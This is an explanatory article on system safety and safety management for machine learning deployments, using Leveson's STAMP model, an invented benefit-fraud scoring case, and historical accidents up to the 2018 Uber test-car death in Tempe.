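# Safety management and control strategies in machine learning deployments, and the hazard of their absence

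## Hazards, controls and safety management: the basic terms

Safety management means creating and maintaining the controls that keep a system from causing harm. These controls, also called control strategies, range from an automatic stop on a machine to an act of parliament. Both terms belong to system safety, the engineering discipline that identifies, eliminates and controls hazards across a whole system, including its people and organisations. The American defence and aerospace industries adopted it after the Second World War. Researchers have since applied it to machine learning, which uses computer methods that find patterns in data to make predictions about new cases.

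Much of the vocabulary comes from *Engineering a Safer World* (2016) by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The terms are part of her accident model, STAMP, which explains accidents by inadequate control. Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) adapted them for an interview study of Dutch public professionals, *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*. They criticise writers on machine learning for using "risk", "hazard" and "challenge" loosely. One earlier study listed both discrimination against minorities and the difficulty of defining human values as "ethical AI risks", without explaining how the two relate. Discrimination is a harm, while defining values is a task that somebody may do badly, and a list that mixes them gives little idea of where to intervene.

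### What a deployment contains

The trained model is only one part of what an organisation puts into service. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes an AI system as a combination of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. The technical artefacts include the model, its training data, the data it receives in daily use and the screen that shows its output. The human agents include the people who act on the output, their supervisors and the people affected by the decisions. The institutions include work procedures, supplier contracts, outside inspectors and the law.

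Safety is a property of this whole combination. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but safe to fire only in the desert. Similarly, a risk score may do little damage when a clerk uses it to decide whom to phone with an offer of help, but a great deal when an agency uses it to stop payments.

Analysts can draw the boundary of a system wherever they like. Leveson advises them to include the conditions that its designers have some control over, because designers cannot be held responsible for the rest.

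### Accidents, hazards and constraints

An accident is an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss. The loss can be death, injury, property damage, pollution, a failed mission or anything else the stakeholders find unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, a manual of hazard analysis, therefore have analysts start by asking the stakeholders what they value and turning each answer into a loss. Who takes part matters a good deal, because if a benefits agency lists only the money it loses to fraud, the analysis will omit a family that goes hungry because of the agency's own mistake.

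A hazard is a state of the system that, in bad enough surrounding conditions, leads to an accident. Leveson writes the relation as a formula:

hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident (loss)

A commuter train that moves with a door open is in a hazardous state. Whether anyone dies depends on whether a passenger is leaning there. If nobody is, Leveson calls the event an incident, meaning a hazardous event without a loss. Engineers can't control where passengers lean, but they can control the door. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) gives a similar example from hospitals, where giving a patient the wrong medication is a hazard even when it does no harm. The risk stays the same after a run of lucky outcomes, although people's perception of it changes.

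The definition excludes some things that people commonly call hazards. Flight is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight could crash, because an aircraft that never flies is useless. For air traffic control, the hazard is two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation. The definition also excludes causes. Leveson and Thomas list brake failure, a hydraulic leak and a distracted operator among those that analysts wrongly record as hazards.

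Delfos and colleagues call such causes risk factors, which include rules, organisational culture and safety policy as well as faults in hardware and software. Biased training data and missing controls are both risk factors in this sense. Calling the absence of safety management a "hazard" is therefore slightly loose, because the absence is a risk factor that makes hazardous states more likely.

A safety constraint is a limit on what the system may do, derived by negating a hazard. If the hazard is a train that starts with a door open, the constraint is that the train must not be able to move until every door is shut. Other constraints apply once the hazard has arisen. If two aircraft come too close, someone or something must detect it and keep them from colliding. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming a device at this stage, because "install a collision avoidance system" rules out other,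 perhaps better, solutions.

Constraints can also conflict. Train doors must stay shut when the train is not at a platform, but passengers must be able to escape between stations in an emergency. Designers have to resolve such conflicts, and they have more options for doing so early in the design process.

### Control strategies and safety management

A control strategy is any means of keeping the system within its constraints. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, sorts the controls at a Dutch chemical plant into four kinds: physical design, such as pressure relief valves; operations, such as work instructions for starting up the reactor; management, such as choosing which operators did that job; and government oversight, through yearly inspections. A machine learning deployment has the same four kinds, except that software largely takes the place of physical devices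 such as valves.

Safety management is the work of creating these strategies and keeping them working. According to Delfos and colleagues, its aim is to allow as much flexibility and performance as the safety constraints permit, so an organisation that forbids everything has not managed safety well. They list committed leadership, a strong safety culture, and education and training among its ingredients. Leveson adds more concrete duties for managers: writing the safety policy, assigning responsibilities along with the authority to carry them out, and setting up channels for receiving reports of trouble.

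A deployment and its surroundings give rise to the risk factors and influence how an organisation manages safety. Management in turn shapes the control strategies, which operators and automatic devices must use to control the system despite the risk factors. If they fail to keep the system within its constraints, it enters a hazardous state, which may lead to an accident. Poor management therefore causes harm indirectly, by leaving operators and devices less able to keep control.

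### The four control conditions

Whether control can succeed depends on four conditions, which Leveson takes from control theory. In that theory, a controller is anything that steers a process, such as a thermostat, a pilot or a government inspectorate.

The goal condition requires the controller to have a goal, such as the set temperature for a thermostat. Where safety is at stake, the goal includes the constraints. A human controller has to know them, because someone who does not know which outcomes to prevent has no basis for weighing safety against speed or cost.

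The action condition requires that the controller be able to affect the state of the system, as a thermostat can by switching on the heating. People need permission to act as well as the means. Delfos and colleagues note that this condition may fail in an office where civil servants cannot criticise the system and the procedures they work with.

The model condition requires the controller to have a model of the process. Here "model" means a representation of how the variables relate, what state the process is in now and how that state can change, not a machine learning model. In a person it is usually called a mental model, and a wrong one can be fatal. In Leveson's example, the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* put to sea in the false belief that the crew had closed the doors to the car deck. Dobbe adds that people who work with AI also need a model of how the AI itself behaves.

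Observability, the remaining condition, means that the controller can find out what state the system is in. Leveson cites accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which the control panel showed the electrical signal to a valve and the operators mistook it for the valve's position. How quickly the information arrives also matters. Water utilities measure chlorine because the reading comes quickly, and they also test samples for bacteria, which is more accurate but takes longer.

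Managers are also controllers, and the same conditions apply to them. The manager of an oil refinery needs to understand how well the crews maintain the safety equipment and how well the staff know their jobs. Without reports from below, that understanding becomes less accurate over time.

### An invented example: selecting benefit claims for fraud investigation

The following case is invented, including its figures. A city office handles 10,000 claims for housing benefit a year. A machine learning model gives each claim a risk score, and every claim above a threshold goes to an investigator, who reads the file and can stop the payment. An analysis of the office might begin like this:

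- Loss: a household with a right to the benefit loses its home.
- Hazard: the office withholds a payment with no sound evidence of fraud beyond the score.
- Constraint: the office must not withhold a payment unless it has such evidence.
- Control in daily operation: the payment software keeps paying until an investigator enters evidence from the file.
- Control by management: the head of investigations rechecks a sample of stopped payments every month and can take the model out of use.
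- Control by law: a claimant whose payment stops has a right to a hearing.

The hazard makes a household homeless only if the household is honest, has no savings and has a landlord who will not wait for the rent. The office controls its own payments, but not these conditions.

The software rule resembles what Leveson calls a passive control, which protects simply by being present. Her example is an old railway signal with a weighted arm that dropped to "stop" if the cable broke. Under the software rule, payments continue unless someone acts. The monthly recheck and the hearing happen only after a payment has stopped, so much depends on the investigator. We can assume she meets all four conditions, then remove them one at a time.

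If the goal condition is not met, she does not know about the constraint, because her instructions mention only a target for recovered money. The software requires evidence, and she is following the office's instructions when she types "high risk score" and stops the payment.

Without the action condition, the official knows the constraint and discovers that she has broken it, because the undeclared income in the file belongs to a neighbour with the same surname. She wants to restart the payment at once, but only the finance department can do that, and it processes corrections once a quarter. The household goes without money for weeks even though the official knows it should be paid.

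Without the model condition, she misunderstands the score. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the model flags 80 of these along with 495 (5 per cent) of the 9,900 honest ones. Her office then receives 575 files, about one in seven of which involve fraud. She has heard that the model "catches 80 per cent of fraud" and concludes that four out of five files on her desk are fraudulent, so she takes a missing payslip as confirmation and enters it as evidence.

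Without observability, a caseworker understands the model's score but sees each file only as it stood on the night the model ran. The claimant has since sent in the missing payslip, but it is in another department's system, so the caseworker stops the payment for lack of proof of income. Her manager can't see the mistake either if the legal department doesn't pass on the results of the hearings.

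The four cases need different remedies, although they look much the same from outside. In each, an investigator stopped an honest household's payment or left it stopped, and the office could truthfully say that a person had checked the file. She needs a clear instruction in one case and the authority to restart payments in another. Training would correct her reading of the score, but it would not fix an out-of-date screen.

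Dobbe applies the same four conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that a risk classification system had played a part. In Dobbe's reading, decisions rested on illegitimate inputs (observability), the system's model left out the effect of a false accusation on a family (model), and the system had no safeguards (goal). The action condition fits less well, because the system did influence decisions. But the families had no way to get a wrong decision reversed, and Dobbe argues that proper safety constraints would have included legal protection and due process for people who disputed the verdict. Investigations into the scandal were still under way when Dobbe wrote, so the analysis is best read as an illustration of how to use the conditions.

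## How missing control came to count as a cause of accidents

For most of the twentieth century, engineers explained an accident by what broke and in what order, and they made machines safer by making the parts stronger. Leveson came to doubt this approach after a safety engineer at Hughes Aircraft called her university department around 1980 for help with the software on a torpedo project. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she describes her next thirty years of work and her discouragement around 2000, when engineers were diligently performing safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. She concluded that the analyses relied on an outdated idea of how accidents happen.

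### Accidents as chains of failures

In the older view, an accident is a chain of events, each directly causing the next. One of Leveson's examples is a pressurised tank. Moisture reaches the metal, the metal corrodes, the weakened tank bursts, and fragments hit people nearby. Engineers can break this chain at any link by coating the steel or making it thicker, fitting a diaphragm that gives way before the tank does, putting up a mesh screen, or lowering the pressure as the tank ages. Leveson accepts that the method works well for simple physical failures like this one.

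Explaining an accident as a chain of events works less well when someone has to decide where the chain begins. In June 1972, the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, and the pilot landed safely only because he had trained himself to steer with the engines. Investigators recommended changes to the design. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, instead blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and settled for a fix to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974, a cargo door opened on a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. After that crash, the American aviation regulator finally ordered modifications that removed the hazard.

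A chain of events also leaves out conditions that build up over years. In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical, which killed at least 2,000 people. In the chain of events, a worker washed some pipes without fitting a safety disk, water leaked into a storage tank, the tank exploded and the wind carried the gas over the town. The company and the Indian government both blamed the worker. But fitting the disk was the maintenance department's job, and the disk was not on its work sheet. The supervisor who should have overseen the washing had lost his post in cost-cutting. To save money, managers had also switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical below 5°C. They were storing it at nearly 20°C and had raised the alarm threshold from 11°C to 20°C to match. Company auditors had reported many of the plant's faults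 two years earlier, but nobody had made sure the plant corrected them.

Half a dozen safeguards were out of action on the night of the release, which looks like an extraordinary coincidence if that night is considered alone. Suppose a plant has five safeguards, each out of order one day in ten. If they fail independently, all five will be down together on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. But if a single budget cut disables all five, they will stay down together until somebody restores the money. Probabilistic risk assessment assigns a probability to each event in a chain and calculates the likelihood of a loss. One of Leveson's main objections to it is that events that look independent may have the same cause in the way the organisation works.

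### Software that works as specified

Software created a further difficulty, because it does not corrode or wear out. The best-known early case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. Hospitals in the United States and Canada had only eleven of the machines. In a lecture on the case, the computer scientist Dror Feitelson traces the overdoses to race conditions in the way the program read the operator's input. These are errors that occur when two parts of a program run at once and the result depends on which finishes first. Timing errors were especially dangerous because the machine had two modes, a weak electron beam and X-rays, and the X-ray mode needed a far more intense beam.

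The Therac-25's code contained errors, so the case does not show that correct code can cause deaths. Leveson and Turner call the case "fairly unique" because of those errors. They write that most computer-related accidents came from errors in the requirements, the document that tells programmers what the software must do. The programmers may have followed it exactly, but whoever wrote it had overlooked some condition in which the machine would have to work.

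The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, fits that description. As the craft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious electrical signals, as expected. The engineers had told the programmers that such signals meant touchdown, so the software shut down the engines and the craft crashed. Nobody had written a requirement to ignore these signals while the craft was more than forty metres up. Because the legs and the software both worked as specified, *Engineering a Safer World* calls this a component interaction accident rather than a component failure accident.

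Some systematic evidence suggests that requirements are the weak point. Leveson cites a study of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered the craft came mostly from faulty requirements and misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. The sample is large, but it covers only two spacecraft and consists of errors caught in testing rather than causes of accidents.

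Leveson separates safety from reliability. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. A chemical plant that makes its product every day while leaking poison is reliable but unsafe. An operator who ignores a written procedure because following it would cause an explosion is unreliable but makes the plant safer. Improving either reliability or safety can worsen the other. For example, a stronger tank bursts less often but may do more damage when it does, because it bursts at a higher pressure.

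The abstract of Leveson and Turner's article blames the Therac-25 accidents on the manufacturer's poor software engineering practices as well as on the software. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, add that overconfidence and poor risk assessment led people to ignore or discount the incidents. The evidence about management is thinner, though. Leveson's later account, *Medical Devices*, notes that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how the company managed the development and checked its quality. Thirty years after the overdoses, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that many engineers were still overconfident in software, and that where machines had hardware backups, software often controlled those too.

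### STAMP and the safety control structure

An investigator using STAMP starts with a safety constraint that somebody or something failed to enforce. At Bhopal, the constraint was that water must not touch the methyl isocyanate. The investigator then asks why each control that should have enforced it was missing or ineffective, and continues up through the organisation and beyond.

The levels of control form the safety control structure. Each level sets limits on the one below through a downward channel and receives feedback through an upward channel on whether those limits are working. The following table simplifies the general structure that *Engineering a Safer World* gives for a regulated American industry such as aviation.

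| Level | Passed down | Reported back |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Laws | Government reports, hearings, news of accidents |
| Regulators, industry associations, unions, insurers, courts | Regulations, standards, certification, penalties | Certification documents, incident reports, whistleblowers' complaints |
| Company management | Safety policy, standards, resources | Status reports, risk assessments, incident reports |
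| Project and operations managers | Work instructions, operating procedures | Problem reports, audit reports, requests for changes |
| Operators and automatic controllers | Commands to the machine | Sensor readings |

The full version has separate but linked branches for developing a system and for operating it. The developers have to tell the operators what they assumed about how people would use the product, and the operators have to report when that use changes. Engineers who designed early pacemakers, for example, assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the device was programmed. When doctors began to use pacemakers in children, somebody needed to revisit the original safety analysis.

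The scheme requires somebody at each level to have a defined responsibility, but government regulation is not essential. Leveson prefers companies to take responsibility themselves, because they directly control the design and the daily work, and would have governments step in where companies are unwilling or unable.

Control can go wrong in four ways, and all four happened at Bhopal. A necessary action may be missing, as the instruction to fit the disk was. It may come too late or stop too soon. The plant did not sound its public warning siren until two hours after workers detected the leak, and then switched it off after five minutes. Someone may take an unsafe action, as managers did when they raised the alarm threshold. Or people may not follow a sound instruction, as happened with the auditors' recommendations.

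The higher levels exist because people at the bottom often can't see the whole system. Some researchers on "high reliability organisations" argue that safety comes from trusting frontline staff, and point to aircraft carriers, where the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson replies that this works because the sailor can only choose the safer option, and because there is little other traffic near a carrier. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. To prevent that, somebody has to plan traffic for the whole airport.

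STAMP also changes how investigators treat human error. In 1995 an American Airlines crew flying to Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the navigation computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. In the computer's database, "R" identified another beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. An investigator could attribute the crash to pilot error, but also to the airline's failure to warn crews about duplicate identifiers, the use of different codes for the same beacon on the printed chart and in the computer, or the lack of an international standard for such databases. Leveson wants investigators to record all of these, because retraining one crew would leave the mismatch in place for the next. She also wants them to stop looking for someone to blame, because people who fear punishment stop reporting mistakes.

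According to STAMP, every accident involves at least one of the four kinds of inadequate control. An investigator who uses the model will therefore always find inadequate control, so the finding is not evidence that the model is right. STAMP is better judged as a search method, by whether it leads people to faults that are worth fixing and that an event chain would have missed, as it arguably does at Bhopal and Cali. Whether companies with better management have fewer accidents is a separate question that requires accident records to answer.

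### Drift towards higher risk

Controls that once worked can also weaken. Leveson takes this idea from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who spent many years on the safety of nuclear power plants. Rasmussen argued that organisations under pressure to cut costs tend to move towards the limits of safe behaviour without anyone deciding to operate dangerously. People in different departments each look for a cheaper or faster way to do their own jobs, and they can't see how their changes combine. Since the movement comes from this search for efficiency rather than from chance, Rasmussen thought it should be predictable and perhaps controllable.

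A long period without accidents speeds up the process. If a company cuts its safety work and nothing happens, the cut looks harmless, and managers find it easier to cut again. Leveson describes this pattern at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. The agency had committed to finishing the core of the International Space Station by February 2004, which left no room for launch delays, and managers received a screen saver that counted down the seconds to the deadline. Safety work tended to find problems and delay launches, so it lost priority. Engineers were finding and fixing many faults in the shuttles, and the head of the manned space programme took this to mean that the risk had fallen more than fivefold. During *Columbia*'s launch, a piece of foam came off the fuel tank and damaged the heat protection on the wing.

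A more recent case is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with a new flight-control subsystem. Two crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the subsystem. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful use in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. But the version in the MAX differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell the pilots. Airlines could not fly the MAX for well over a year.

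The pressure in this account is the kind Rasmussen described, but the account does not include a gradual slide from a safer state, which is what "drift" means. Boeing's argument from the tanker resembles another fault in Leveson's catalogue, in which one part of a system changes and the rest does not. For example, engineers reused guidance software from the Ariane 4 rocket in the Ariane 5, which flew a different path, and lost the rocket shortly after launch. In both cases, engineers could infer little about the new setting from a good record in the old one.

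Showing that drift happens is easier than showing that anyone can predict it. Investigators reconstruct it after an accident, when they know which compromise mattered, and they rarely study organisations that made similar compromises without having an accident. Leveson believes that if the foam had not destroyed *Columbia*, some other fault would eventually have destroyed a shuttle. That may well be true, given how many faults engineers were finding, but nobody can test it.

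### What Leveson asks of safety management

If control tends to weaken, somebody has to maintain it. *Engineering a Safer World* lists nine ingredients of effective safety management, and Leveson illustrates most of them with a company or agency that had or lacked them.

- Commitment and leadership: senior managers take part in safety work themselves. On the American B-1B bomber, the programme manager or his deputy chaired the meetings that made safety decisions, and contractors noticed.
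- A written safety policy: it tells staff which goal comes first when safety conflicts with cost or schedule. Leveson has met companies that had none because "everyone knows safety is important in our business".
- Risk awareness and communication: warnings reach people who can act on them. Before an airliner took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, maintenance workers had found the temporary taxi routes confusing but did not know whom to tell.
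- Controls on drift: safety standards stay out of the hands of managers who answer for the schedule. NASA moved its standards outside the individual projects after *Columbia*.
- A strong safety culture: people can admit mistakes. In 2005 a Japanese train driver, on the phone trying to avoid a report about a minor infraction, failed to slow for a curve, and he and 106 passengers died.
- A control structure with assigned responsibilities: the early American missile programmes made safety everyone's job, and after many incidents concluded that it needed a leader.
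- A safety information system: it records known hazards, the assumptions behind the design, past incidents and what the company did about them.
- Continual improvement: somebody checks that the company has carried out an investigator's recommendations and that they worked.
- Education and training: this includes managers, who should also know how to decide when safety and production conflict.

Safety staff also need the right place in the organisation. In a separate quality department, they tend to check designs after the important decisions have been made, and may lack the prestige to change them. If they report to the project manager, they depend on someone judged on cost and speed. Leveson wants safety work to be part of everyday engineering, with independent people who can overrule the project on technical questions.

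### Is missing management a hazard or a cause?

Strictly speaking, missing safety management is a cause of hazards, or risk factor, not a hazard itself. A railway with no safety policy, training or person in charge of safety is not in a hazardous state while all its trains happen to be running with their doors shut, but a well-managed railway is in one if a single train is running with a door open.

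Many writers use "hazard" more loosely, sometimes after defining it strictly. Kroll and colleagues define hazards as system states that precede losses, but they also describe organisational practices that "present as hazards" and call a permanent rush culture a "cultural hazard". The ordinary English meaning is broader than Leveson's definition. It covers anything that could do harm, including a company without safety management.

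Leveson's own advice to draw a system's boundary around what one can control better supports the looser usage. The designer of a train door controls the door, but a railway regulator may regard the whole industry as the system, and can require every company to have trained staff and a safety manager. To that regulator, a company with neither looks like an unsafe state of the system. Leveson also says that no set of hazards is right or wrong, and that stakeholders have to agree on which to avoid.

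For many purposes the choice of word makes no difference, since a company should fix the absence whatever it is called. It matters most when analysts turn a hazard into a constraint by stating its opposite. The hazard "the train moves with a door open" becomes a rule that trains must not move with a door open, which an inspector can check on the platform. If the hazard is "the company has no safety management", the constraint is only that the company must have some, and it can meet that by appointing an officer and writing documents without changing how it runs its trains.

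Mixing causes with hazards also makes the list of hazards harder to use. Leveson advises starting with a short list, seldom more than a dozen hazards even for complex systems, because long lists full of causes become disorganised and leave things out. Absent management would also fit poorly on such a list, since it can contribute to every other item. A better approach is to ask who is responsible for controlling each hazard. If nobody is responsible for several of them, the analyst has found the missing management and knows which hazards it affects.

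### Normal accidents and paper safety

Some critics doubt that management can prevent accidents in very complex systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some accidents are "normal". Kroll and colleagues describe a failure of this kind as something the system could always do, and say the designers would probably have designed it out if they had foreseen it. On this view, managers cannot write a control for an interaction nobody has imagined, and adding safeguards may create new interactions.

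Leveson rejects the conclusion that accidents are inevitable, and points to industries and companies that avoid them. Kroll and colleagues draw on Perrow, but they also deny that disasters such as Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* were unforeseeable. In each case someone knew of the danger and the organisation did not act. The DC-10 fits this reply well, because the Windsor incident had exposed the fault almost two years before the Paris crash. The Mars Polar Lander fits Perrow better, because each team understood its own part but nobody saw how the parts would interact. Better managers could have prevented the Paris crash by acting on a known danger, but to save the lander they would have had to discover the danger first. For such cases, Leveson proposes looking for dangerous interactions during design, which may find many of them but can't guarantee to find them all.

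Another objection is that safety management can turn into paperwork. Leveson herself warns of a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time proving that a system is safe and little time making it safe. After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the accident report criticised a "culture of paper safety". Some safety researchers use the term "safety clutter" for procedures and documents that accumulate in the name of safety without making the work safer.

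Safety paperwork can do harm as well as waste time. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, its operator, Transocean, had a system for tracking health and safety issues on board. Nearly all the workers whom investigators interviewed thought it was counterproductive, and many entered fake data to get around it. Managers on shore therefore got a distorted picture of the rig, whereas without the system they might have known that they lacked information.

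### Does safety management reduce accidents?

The evidence in *Engineering a Safer World* that good management prevents accidents comes mainly from two sources. One is research that compared otherwise similar safe and unsafe companies. Top managers' concern for safety distinguished the two groups best, followed by an effective safety information system. These findings support two of the nine ingredients. However, such comparisons cannot rule out that having few accidents makes it easier for companies to keep good records and keep managers concerned about safety.

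The other source is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. In April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board. A court of inquiry concluded that a faulty joint in a seawater pipe had let water into the engine room. During the last overhaul, the shipyard had tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 joints of this type and found 14 per cent of those tested substandard. The Navy let the submarine sail even though that rate suggested more than 400 bad joints in all.

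The Navy set up SUBSAFE within two months, only to keep the hull watertight and to make sure that a flooding submarine can get back to the surface. The managers who answer for cost and schedule may choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A separate safety office checks both. A submarine gets its certificate only if inspectors can verify the evidence for each critical part, however good the work may be. The Navy has to renew the evidence whenever anyone works on those parts.

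Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 15 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. From the start of SUBSAFE to 2011, when Leveson first published the book, it lost no certified submarine. The earlier rate exaggerates the contrast, because it includes old boats and the years of the Second World War. Three of the losses came after 1945, or about one every six years. At that rate the Navy could have expected to lose about eight more by 2011. If losses occur at random, the chance of losing none would be about 1 in 3,000. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a rate based on three losses is very uncertain.

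It is harder to say how much of the improvement is due to SUBSAFE. The programme deals with flooding and leaves fire and weapons to other safety programmes, yet no certified submarine has been lost to those causes either. Something else must have improved too, perhaps the other programmes, the design of the boats or the training of the crews. The Navy lost one uncertified submarine, the *Scorpion*, in 1968, after postponing its SUBSAFE inspections to save time. Leveson treats the loss as a lesson about skipping the programme, even though she says the most likely cause was one of the submarine's own torpedoes exploding on board, which SUBSAFE was never meant to prevent.

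The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has issued standards for safety management systems, and individual countries strongly recommend or require that airlines have them. These systems are broader and looser than SUBSAFE. An airline can have the policy, the risk register and the training courses without anyone who has the authority of the Navy's inspectors, who can refuse to certify a submarine. SUBSAFE's record is therefore good evidence for independent inspectors with a narrow task and the power to refuse certification, but much weaker evidence for safety management systems in general.

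## Early control strategies for machine learning and the 2018 Uber test-car death

The Navy's inspectors check submarines against designs that engineers specified in advance. By contrast, a machine learning model gets much of its behaviour from its training data, and in 2016 the field still had no general definition of safety for such models. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) proposed a definition, along with four strategies that engineers in other fields already used to achieve safety. In March 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and federal investigators traced the death partly to how Uber managed safety.

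### Four strategies from engineering

Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. An outcome counts as harmful only if the harm to people passes some threshold, so a spam filter that loses an email mostly falls outside the definition. Risk is the expected harm, which people can calculate when they know how likely each outcome is. Epistemic uncertainty arises when nobody knows those probabilities, although they could in principle be found out.

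The distinction matters because of how models learn. A standard algorithm takes m examples and looks for the rule h with the smallest average error:

average error = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Here x is an input, y is the right answer, and L measures how far the model's answer is from it. A low average L reduces risk but not uncertainty. The training examples may come from conditions that differ from those in which the model is used. Some situations may be so rare that the training data contain no examples of them, and in those cases the model's answer depends entirely on assumptions built into the method.

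The four strategies are meant to deal with uncertainty as well as risk:

- Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when an airship flies without hydrogen. In machine learning, this can mean using a model that people can read. When IBM built one to predict which employees would resign, its developers discovered that the model relied partly on contracts that had tied the staff of an acquired company to IBM for a fixed period. That pattern would not continue.
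- Safety reserves leave a margin between the expected load and the load that causes failure. A developer might require that a model's expected harm to a protected group be at most 5/4 of its expected harm to everyone else.
- Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it stops working, as an electrical circuit does when a fuse blows. A model can decline to make a prediction and pass the case to a person. The IBM team did this with unusual employees, such as one in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion.
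- Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as audits, training and posted warnings. One example from machine learning is publishing the data so that outsiders can look for problems.

Varshney and Alemzadeh offer the list as a research agenda and do not test whether it prevents accidents. Most of it concerns model design. They include audits and training but do not say who should run them or make sure they continue, which is the part Leveson calls safety management.

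They also point out that safe fail can rely on a person only if the person has time to look at the case. A system that acts within milliseconds needs something automatic, like the dead man's switch on a train. Developers of self-driving cars were nevertheless considering designs that returned control to the driver when the software was in trouble. Uber's test cars also depended on a person to take over.

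### The seconds before the crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, which had been in control for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was responsible for taking over in an emergency.

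The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The following table is a simplified version of their reconstruction.

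| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 | Classified her as a bicycle, at first not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
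| 1.2 | 43 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognised an emergency, but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Gave up control when Vasquez turned the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for such crossings, using motorised dummies on a closed course.

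Uber's engineers had deliberately designed the software to hold back, as it did 1.2 seconds before impact. They worried that false alarms would make the cars brake violently, so in an emergency the software waited one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. If it then calculated that its maximum permitted braking could not prevent a crash, it slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

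The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

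Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard Volvo either avoided hitting the dummy or slowed significantly first. The conflict between the two systems could also be resolved. By the time Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had changed the frequency of its own radars and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority, so that both could run together.

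Vasquez did not make up for the lack of automatic emergency braking. She looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and did not look up until about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

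The operator in the fatal crash was alone in the car. Uber used to put two people in each test car: one watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, after installing a tablet that made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that the change allowed it to run more cars. But the remaining operator occasionally had to look away from the road to touch the screen, and had no colleague to spot a danger or notice if the operator stopped watching the road.

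### What was missing at Uber

At the time of the crash, Uber's Tempe centre had 40 test cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors, or about 16 operators per supervisor. The Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, handled safety as an extra duty. The group also had no formal safety plan setting out which departments and staff were responsible for assessing risk.

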